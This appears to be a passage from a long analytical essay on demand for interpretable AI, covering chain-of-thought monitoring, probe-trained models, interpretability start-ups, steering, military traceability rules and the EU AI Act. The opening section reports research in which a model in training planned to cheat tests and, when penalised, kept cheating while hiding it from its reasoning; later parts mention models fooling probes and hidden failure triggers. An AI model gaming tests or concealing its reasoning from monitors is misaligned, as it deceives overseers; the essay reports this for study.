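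### Reading a model's reasoning during training

Developers can sometimes find a flaw just by reading a model's chain of thought. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second language model to monitor the reasoning of a model that was learning to solve programming problems. The model in training sometimes wrote that it planned to cheat, for example by making a program stop early so that the tests would count as passed. A monitor that could read this reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. Developers can then close the loophole before the model trains further on exploiting it.

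Baker and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. Readable reasoning is therefore useful for debugging as long as developers use it to fix the tests. If they instead train the model to produce reasoning that looks good, the flaw may remain but no longer show up in the reasoning.

### Training with internal features

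The clearest recent improvement came from using a model's internals in its training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check thousands of claims in Gemma's answers, then trained probes to predict the results from Gemma's internal numbers.

When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the system prompts Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes score the withdrawal or correction, and reinforcement learning rewards Gemma for high scores. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

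The full system reduced false claims by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes about 90 on its own. Inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma writes it prevents another 35 in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves fix 13 more, which leaves 42. Most of the improvement therefore depends on keeping the probes running while customers use the model. The original model with the same probes and no extra training achieved about half of the total reduction.

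The trained Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer, as before, so it did not simply become more cautious. Its scores on standard tests stayed about the same, apart from a drop of two percentage points on one test of general knowledge. However, Gemini both labelled the training examples and graded the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular judgements. The researchers work for Goodfire and so have a commercial interest, although they checked many of the labels by hand.

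Reading Gemma's internals with probes worked better than asking Gemma to judge its own corrections. When Gemma wrote 256 possible corrections and graded them in words, its choices were right nearly 15 percentage points less often than the probes' choices. The internals contained information about which corrections were good that Gemma could not put into words when asked.

Training a model against a probe carries the same risk as punishing its chain of thought, because the model might learn to fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the probes on an unchanged copy of the original model. Gemma then learned the intended behaviour, but they acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

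### How much inspection is worth

| Model | Flaw | How researchers identified it | Change | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier | Relied on a source tag | Heatmaps | None reported | None |
| Pneumonia network | Relied on the hospital | Test at a new hospital | Balanced the training data | AUC at the new hospital rose from 0.641 to 0.732 |
| COVID-19 networks | Relied on markers and position | Tests at new hospitals, then heatmaps | None reported | None |
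| Biography classifier | Relied on gender | Planted, then located with a sparse autoencoder | Removed 55 features and retrained | Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Switched languages | Visible in its answers, then traced using internals | None reported | None |
| Gemma 3 12B | Made false claims | Known in advance, then located with probes | Trained on probe scores and added live corrections | False claims fell by 58% |

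Only the biography classifier and Gemma measurably improved because of inspection, and in both cases the developers already knew what kind of flaw they were looking for. This affects the bank's choice. The earlier calculation assumed that staff would catch every hidden fault in a readable model. If inspection catches only a fraction c of the faults that testing would miss, the unreadable model is the better purchase when

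g > b + s × c × F.

With a performance gain (g) of 5% of annual profit, an expected loss (F) of 6%, and a bank that bears the whole loss (s = 1), readability with no other benefit pays for itself only if it lets the bank catch more than 83% of those faults. The audits give no evidence that current tools come close to that. But if faster debugging (b) were worth 4% of annual profit, catching 17% would be enough.

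However, faster debugging does little to favour systems built from readable parts. Apart from the horse classifier and Caruana's pneumonia model, the models in these cases were all neural networks without labelled parts, which researchers inspected after training. A company that wants easier debugging can buy better interpretability tools and keep its end-to-end network.

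## Will customers pay for models they can inspect and steer?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected interpretability to win customers. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) argued that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. For some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, the law also requires an explanation that the models can't provide. Anthropic would therefore try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. Amodei advised competitors who disliked this plan to invest in interpretability too.

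Anthropic gains this advantage only if some customers refuse to buy a model they can't read. Nubank, by contrast, moved every customer in one market to a less readable model because it predicted default better. Amodei also wanted an "MRI for AI", a more powerful tool than anything on sale in 2026. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. In December 2026, its interpretability team still did not consider its own tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

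### Tools for companies that train models

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is the best-known seller of interpretability tools. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. It announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers find features inside two open Llama models and strengthen or weaken them. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one. A bank could have run a million loan applications of 1,000 tokens each through the larger model for $1,900, so price was probably not the main obstacle to using it.

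Goodfire's newer product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's own model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, it costs businesses $1,000 per user per month, and research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost millions of dollars. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers Silico to companies that train or fine-tune models. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't access the internals that Silico would examine.

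Some of Goodfire's advertised results need qualifying. The company says it halved a language model's hallucinations. *Understand and debug your AI model* also advertises a method about 90 times cheaper than using a language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Both claims appear to describe the Gemma experiment by Prasad and colleagues, in which most of the improvement depended on live probes and one test score fell slightly.

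Goodfire's scientific customers have a different reason to look inside a model. A biologist may want to know what the model has learned even if its predictions are already excellent, and the most valuable thing the tools could find is a concept unfamiliar to biologists. Goodfire's partners include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Goodfire says it discovered a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another partner, Prima Mente.

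The leading AI developers are potential customers too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The breaches harmed OpenAI directly, so it had good reason to pay for an explanation. It considered paying more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

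### A language model built from named concepts

Guide Labs, another start-up, builds readable parts into a model from the beginning. In February 2026, it released the weights of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that a transformer first computes a vector h in the usual way. A concept module then splits the vector into three parts:

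h = k + u + e

Here k is a sum of directions for named concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The second part, u, is a sum of directions for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model developed itself, and e is the remainder. The model's score for each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it divides exactly into a contribution from each concept.

Guide Labs claimed at the launch of *Steerling-8B* (2026) that more than 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concept module, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Suppose the word "refuse" gets a score of 10, with 4 points from named concepts, 4.5 from unnamed ones and 1.5 from outside the concept module. The concept module then supplies 85% of the score, but an inspector has names for the concepts behind only 40% of it.

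Guide Labs also advertised that customers could trace an output to the training data that "drove" it. Madsen and colleagues make a weaker claim in their technical paper. Their search finds training texts that the model represents in a similar way, but they do not claim those texts influenced the output.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection because the concepts feed directly into the word scores. However, a concept may contain more than its label suggests, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The transformer that activates the concepts is as hard to read as any other. An inspector could learn that "irregular income" raised the score for "refuse",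 but not how the model classified the applicant's income as irregular.

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept module slightly reduced performance, and that this reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also matched the human labels better. If this holds for much larger models, it will be strong evidence against the premise that human concepts limit a system's performance. So far, the evidence comes from the company that built the model and covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

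Customers, though, can compare Steerling with the best models of any size. After its main training run, it solved 14% of problems on a grade-school mathematics test and 4.9% on a coding test. A short trial of further training raised these scores to 32.8% and 5.5%, and Guide Labs then ran a version of that training 15 times as long. The main run took about 161,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $320,000 at $2 an hour. Much of the gap between Steerling and the leading models is therefore probably due to lower spending rather than readability, but a customer who chooses Steerling still has to accept all of it.

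### Steering compared with prompting

Both companies also offer steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers directly. The simplest method adds a vector to the model's internal state as it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for a concept and α is the strength. To make a bank's chatbot more formal, an engineer could find v by averaging the model's vectors over formal replies and subtracting the average over casual ones.

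Suppose the vectors have only two entries, the direction for formality is v = (0, 1), and the model's state before it greets a customer is h = (3, 1). The model scores "Hey" as 1.5 times the first entry minus half the second, which gives 4. It scores "Hello" as the first entry plus half the second, which gives 3.5, so "Hey" is more likely. Steering with a strength of 3 changes the state to (3, 4). "Hey" now scores 2.5 and "Hello" scores 5. A strength of 30 would make the second entry so large that the first, which holds everything else about the conversation, would hardly matter, and the chatbot might produce formal nonsense.

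The obvious alternative is to ask the chatbot to be formal. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared the two approaches on Google's Gemma 2 models. It measured how well each method got the model to express a chosen concept while still writing fluently and following the user's instructions. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders did much worse. *Steering LLMs?* has since disputed the result for sparse autoencoders.

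Madsen and colleagues adapted this test for Steerling. They used 72 concepts, and a language model graded each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low:

overall score = 2 ÷ (1/concept + 1/quality)

| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
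| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering introduced the concept more strongly than prompting did but made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs responded by training the model to react to steering, so these scores describe an earlier version. But that version was already built for steering and had no training specifically aimed at following instructions, and prompting still did better overall.

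Steering should be most useful when written instructions would fail or interfere. Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and telling the model that it was not in a test would hardly have had the same effect. Steering may also be harder for users to defeat, since they can sometimes talk a model out of its written instructions but can't remove a steering vector with a prompt. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs claims that its customers can trace a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, to particular concepts and suppress those concepts without retraining the model.

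Steering can work even on very large models. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* describes a live demonstration in which Goodfire steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, to use Gen Z slang without breaking its ability to use tools. But a customer could also get slang by asking for it in a prompt, so this example gives little reason to pay for steering.

Anthropic gave a similar demonstration with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because researchers had amplified one feature. But customers of the large developers control models mainly through written instructions, and the results from AxBench suggest that most of them lose little by not steering features directly.

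### Why developers hide the reasoning

The chain of thought is the part of a model's working that customers could most easily read, but leading developers often withhold it or provide only summaries, partly to prevent copying. A rival could collect the full reasoning for thousands of questions and train its own model to imitate it, which is much cheaper than developing the ability from scratch. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in 2024, it charged customers for reasoning tokens they could not read.

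Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from a model, and revealing its reasoning would let copycats take 5% of that revenue. To make up the loss, the developer would need to earn another $50 million a year from business customers who value the reasoning. That is $5,000 each if there are 10,000 such customers, or $500,000 each if there are only 100. The developer might therefore hide the reasoning from everyone, even if a few customers would pay a lot to see it. It could also show the reasoning only to those customers, under contracts that forbid copying.

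OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning from customers, but this is weak evidence about demand, because its main stated reason is not commercial. Sales of these models do show that many companies will buy a model without seeing its full reasoning.

### What buyers may want instead

Surveys about trust in AI can easily overstate the demand for readable internals. Contrary Research argues that AI's opacity contributes to companies' problems with it. It reports that 47% of organisations had suffered at least one negative consequence from using generative AI, and that 77% of companies in 2022 considered AI compliance a top priority. But a company that has suffered from wrong answers may only want a more accurate model, and a compliance officer may be satisfied with good logs. Contrary Research also cites a 2023 mistake by Google's Bard chatbot that wiped more than $100 billion off the company's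 market value, but an ordinary fact-check could have caught that mistake.

Many of the benefits that buyers might seek from legibility have cheaper substitutes:

| What the buyer needs | Substitute | What readable internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Tests on the buyer's own cases | Faults that the tests miss |
| A record of an incident | Logs of inputs, outputs and actions | Causes that the logs don't show |
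| Protection from losses | A warranty or insurance | A lower chance of the loss |
| Control over tone and content | Prompts | Control that is harder for users to undo |
| A reason for each loan decision | A scorecard | Reasons from a more complex model |
| New scientific knowledge | Ordinary research, which may be slower | The patterns the model has found |

A warranty can shift the demand for legibility from the bank to the developer. In the earlier example, the unreadable loan model raised a bank's profit by 5% but had an expected loss of 6%, so a bank that bore the whole loss would choose the readable one. If the developer promised to cover half the loss, the bank's share would fall to 3% and it would choose the unreadable model. The developer would then bear the other half of the loss at every bank it supplied, so it would have more reason to understand its model.

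Buyers also find it much harder to judge how legible a model is than how accurate it is. A bank can test a model's predictions on its own past loans, but experts disagree about how much interpretability tools reveal. After Cammarata argued that neural networks were mostly readable, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to Newsroom America's report on the post (2026). Buyers have no simple way to settle that dispute before they sign a contract.

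A proper test of demand would offer buyers two models with the same accuracy, logs, warranty and prompt controls, only one of them readable, and measure how much more they would pay for the readable one. The nearest evidence is Goodfire's public list of customers and partners, which the company chooses to make itself look good. Early users of Ember included the internet company Rakuten and two firms that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Most of the early users and later partners are organisations that build, test or study models, not companies that buy finished ones.

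On this evidence, demand for readable internals is narrow. It is strongest among scientists and AI developers, and most other customers can get much of what they need from substitutes. A few developers supply a large share of the market, so their customers could still benefit if those developers understood their models better. But a developer can meet its own needs by buying tools to read its existing networks, without building models like Steerling or showing customers what it finds.

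## Do armed forces want AI they can trace or AI that acts fastest?

Few private customers insist on AI with readable internals, but several armed forces have an official requirement to understand the AI they use. They also buy weapons that must act before a person could think the decision through. How far these demands conflict depends on what counts as understanding under the official policies.

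### What the official principles require

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including one that its AI should be traceable (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Full traceability means being able to reconstruct how people built a system and why it produced a given output. The principle mostly covers how the system was built. Staff need an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, and auditors must be able to check the methods, data sources and design documents.

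A supplier that kept good records could meet this standard with a network that nobody can read. If a network that spots missiles failed in fog, the buyer could use the records to find out whether its developers had ever trained it on foggy images. But the records would not show which concepts the network uses.

NATO adopted six AI principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The one on explainability and traceability says that AI should be appropriately understandable, and relies on reviews and testing for this. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, goes further in requiring designers to build in ways for people to understand a system and its outputs, but it also says that complete transparency about every system is neither practicable nor desirable. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, turns the British principles into instructions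 for project teams. All three documents use "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves each buyer to decide how much understanding is enough.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must use technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain, to a degree that depends on how bad a failure could be. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

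The directive requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but not that a person approve each attack. The US government has deliberately left that phrase vague, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive also exempts some of the fastest weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. Breaking Defense reports that no weapon had needed the review by 2019, and that officials can waive it for urgent military needs.

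These requirements come from the 2023 text. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version by early September and yearly reviews after that, so a supplier can't rely on the wording for long. A 2021 memo developed the ethical principles into six tenets for responsible AI. The official who led an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, told NPR that the tenets were guidance, not a department instruction.

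The GAO's findings suggest that the guidance has limited influence. The agency surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

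### What DARPA learned about explanations

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It funded teams to build models that people could understand, with little loss of performance, and to test whether explanations helped users. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's findings to pursue and operators deciding when to rely on an autonomous machine.

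Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations. A second saw which parts of the game most affected the agent's choices, a third saw the rewards it expected from each possible action, and a fourth saw both. Only the fourth group understood the agent significantly better than the first. But they had to make much more mental effort, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than all the other groups.

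David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the whole programme in 2021. The programme's studies had about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised volunteers online. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, though reading them could take so much effort that people did worse.

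Armed forces that buy what their operators prefer could therefore end up with explanations that don't improve decisions and may even make them worse. In a separate 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

Gunning and colleagues also reported that making a model explain itself can sometimes improve its performance, because the explanations give it more to learn from, although they cautioned that this may not be true in all cases. Their finding is evidence against the premise that human concepts always hold a system back. The programme provides less evidence about developers who inspect a weapon for months before anyone uses it, because they don't have to interpret an explanation while making a decision.

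### Decisions too fast for people

Missile defence leaves the least time for human judgement. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun system that protects ships, reportedly takes 5.5 seconds to detect and destroy a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. That is long enough for a person to press a button, but leaves very little time to work out whether the radar contact is a missile.

| Event | Approximate time |
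|---|---|
| Gap between pulses of a radar that sends 1,000 a second | 0.001 seconds |
| A person pressing a button when an expected light appears | 0.25 seconds |
| Goalkeeper detecting and destroying a fast missile | 5.5 seconds |
| A person reading a 50-word explanation | 12 seconds |
| Takeoff of Iran Air Flight 655 to the missile launch that destroyed it | 7 minutes |

In the last row, people made the decision. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crew had several minutes to decide, which can be too little for people under pressure.

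Electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio, can be faster still. If a radar changes its signal with every pulse, a jammer has about a thousandth of a second to respond. The radar would send 250 pulses before a person could press a button.

Drone buyers who expect jamming will pay for independence even when speed hardly matters, because the operator might have plenty of time but no working radio link. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets after jamming has cut it off. In a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

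Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from a group that campaigns about civilian harm, argues that intelligence analysts also have too much data to process at the speed armed forces want, so they rely more on AI. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI may choose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

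### Fast weapons with readable rules

A weapon can act too fast for human review and still use criteria that people can read. Phalanx, an American gun system that has protected ships since 1980, can search for threats, evaluate them and fire without waiting for a person. It checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed falls between set limits and whether it could still turn to hit the ship. Engineers can read these criteria years before an attack, even though nobody can review them during one.

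Speed can favour readable rules, since a few comparisons take less computation than a large network. The neural network in the chess engine Stockfish, for example, ran more slowly than the handwritten formulas it replaced. The pressure to use unreadable networks comes mostly from complicated input rather than the need for speed. Short rules can work well against an incoming missile, because radar has already reduced it to a position and a velocity. But a drone looking for a tank under camouflage netting has to interpret a camera image with millions of pixels, and nobody has written adequate rules for that.

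Investigators can also reconstruct fast decisions afterwards. Crew members on the *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but recordings from the ship's combat system showed that it was climbing. If a neural network had made the decision, investigators could run the same version on the recorded input and study it with interpretability tools for as long as they liked.

This works less well for a drone that explodes when it reaches its target. The explosion destroys the record of what its camera saw, and jamming may have stopped the drone from sending a copy. Armed forces most need independent drones where radio fails, which is also where they are least likely to recover the evidence.

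Speed conflicts with one form of legibility, the chain of thought. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second needs ten seconds to produce 1,000 tokens of reasoning, nearly twice as long as the Goalkeeper naval gun system takes to destroy a missile. That delay would hardly matter to officers planning an operation over several hours, but they have a reason to choose a model that writes less if it has to assess thousands of possible targets a day.

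### What the Pentagon asked of suppliers in 2026

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gives high priority to fast adoption in its January 2026 AI strategy. The memo describes the change to AI as "a race" (Department of War, 2026). In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

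Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a new "model parity" requirement for contractors, meant to get the latest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release. Benchmarks for a model's objectivity also become a primary purchasing criterion, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*. These benchmarks can measure whether answers look objective, but not whether the stated reasons are the real ones. AI contracts must also let the military use a model for "any lawful use". None of these terms requires a supplier to show how its model reaches an answer.

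The terms led to a dispute with Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions. The dispute was about permitted uses, not legibility, but it showed other suppliers that they could lose government business if they insisted on their own conditions.

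Trump's June 2026 order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its public text never mentions traceability or explanation. The order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them, so an unreadable network with good logs and a reliable off switch could qualify. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" towards given objectives. Interpretability tools could help with that, but a supplier might also achieve it with fine-tuning or written instructions.

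The memorandum also gives the military a strong reason to want better tools for reading models, perhaps unintentionally. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A contract can forbid a supplier from doing this, but the government would still need a way to detect a hidden instruction that makes a model fail when it receives a particular signal. Tests would miss the instruction unless they happened to include that signal. The tools for reading models available in 2026 would often miss it too, judging by how rarely AI auditors found a planted motive.

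Congress considered a rule closer to the full meaning of traceability. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would require records of the "data and logic" behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. For a neural network, though, "logic" could mean anything from a label and a confidence score to a full account of the network's internal concepts. A supplier would prefer to record only the label and score because that is much cheaper.

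### Obstacles to inspection before use

People can inspect a fast weapon beforehand only if they have the access, data and time to do it, and secrecy limits access. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon under Directive 3000.09. Independent researchers found many of the known shortcuts in medical and commercial models, but they usually can't examine a secret weapon. Government analysts with clearance can, but there are far fewer of them.

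Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. An enemy that captures a drone may be able to extract its network and study it with the same interpretability tools its designers use. If the drone identifies tanks mainly by their gun barrels, an enemy that can read the network would learn to hide the barrels. Armed forces therefore want systems that only their own side can read, and publishing how a system works could make it less effective.

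Realistic test data are scarce because live tests are expensive and enemies change their methods. If a weapon completes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After 30 perfect firings, p is about 9.5%, so the weapon could still fail almost once in ten uses. It takes about 300 perfect firings to lower p to 1%. Having few tests makes inspection more valuable but also harder. A probe for detecting enemy decoys needs examples of decoys, and the most important ones may be those the enemy has not used yet.

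The Pentagon is also short of oversight staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The Senate draft would have a separate testing office check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

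Fear of falling behind makes these problems worse, because an officer who delays a weapon for more tests may get the blame if a rival attacks first. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when facing "a fast-moving threat". A weapon can therefore reach the battlefield without anyone having read its AI's internal concepts, even if reading them was technically possible.

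### Why armed forces might still pay for legibility

Armed forces face opponents who try to make their systems fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a camera-equipped robot without being detected. Engineers had spent six days training its software on Marines walking around. The robot detected none of the eight, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who disguised himself as a fir tree.

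The software had apparently learned to recognise people walking upright, a shortcut that stopped working once people tried to avoid detection. Eight Marines exposed the flaw in a practical test, without any interpretability tools. But they could try only a few tricks, and knowing which cues the software used could have helped the engineers predict others.

Friendly fire gives armed forces a more direct stake because they bear nearly all of the loss, so s would be close to 1 in the inequality for the bank's choice between loan models. But readable rules don't always prevent such accidents. In 1996, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing its practice target. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. Knowing the rules made it easier to establish what went wrong, but people would have had to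 apply that knowledge in time to prevent the accident.

When civilians bear the loss, s is lower. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The operators could no longer control the drones, which developers had trained to target fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime.

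Legal review could have caught the second problem without anyone reading the drones' internals. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers could have objected to "fuel canister" as a target as soon as they saw the training labels, because civilians use fuel canisters too. They would need interpretability tools to find less obvious problems, such as the network recognising water containers as fuel. Military lawyers therefore need to know what a weapon treats as a target, but not necessarily every step of its computation.

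Commanders also decide how much of a weapon's autonomy to use. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission on their own but that, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision to attack. If commanders limit a weapon because they don't trust it, evidence about its internals could lead them to let it act faster. Readable internals would then be a military advantage, provided the evidence was sound and not just persuasive.

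Mass production lowers the cost of inspecting each weapon's network, but frequent updates raise it. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 and aims to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Suppose it costs $5 million to inspect a drone's network thoroughly. For 100,000 identical drones, that is $50 each, a small cost given that an enemy who finds one effective trick can use it against all of them. But if engineers replace the network every month to keep up with the enemy, twelve inspections a year would cost $600 per drone. For a $1,000 drone, that could be enough to make the military skip most inspections.

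## Does the law require that a model's internals be readable?

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires a model's internal concepts to be readable. Laws in the EU, the United States and China require documentation, test results or, for some decisions, an explanation of an output. The closest thing to a readability requirement is in a voluntary EU code, which has a clause about models whose chain of thought has become harder to read.

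A bank with a model like Nubank's nuFormer could meet most of these demands without reading the model. It could document the 24 layers and the training data, and report test results showing how well the model ranks new customers. To explain a refusal, it could edit the applicant's record, run the model again, and tell the applicant that fewer late payments would have changed the result. A rule about internals would require the bank to show which concepts the network used to reach the score.

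### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 11 requires the supplier to write technical documentation before selling such a system or putting it into use. An annex lists the required contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, test results and "the relevance of the different parameters". A strict reading of that phrase could cover all 330 million weights in nuFormer, which nobody could describe one by one. The Act does not define "parameters", so a supplier would probably list the inputs and the main settings.

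Article 13 comes closer to requiring readable internals. Suppliers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its outputs. But a bank can interpret a risk score without knowing how the network produced it. If eight in every hundred past customers with a score of 0.08 fell behind on their payments, the bank can read a new customer's 0.08 as about an 8% chance of falling behind. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to help explain its outputs, which seems to allow systems with no such ability.

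Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, and override or stop the system. The Act lists the available interpretation tools and methods as an example of what to take into account. As tools for reading networks improve, a regulator could argue that suppliers should provide them. Courts are unlikely to settle this before the article applies.

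Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar right in data-protection law. It held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the right, but that telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

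Such an explanation can be true and still leave out a lot. A bank could find a change to a customer's details that would reverse a refusal without discovering that the network also relies on the customer's home region.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

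Article 86's start date is less clear. The article belongs to the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, so a refused applicant could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so it is hard to use before the rules that classify systems apply.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore adopt an unreadable model in 2027 and keep it exempt for years by avoiding major design changes.

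### What developers must tell the EU about language models

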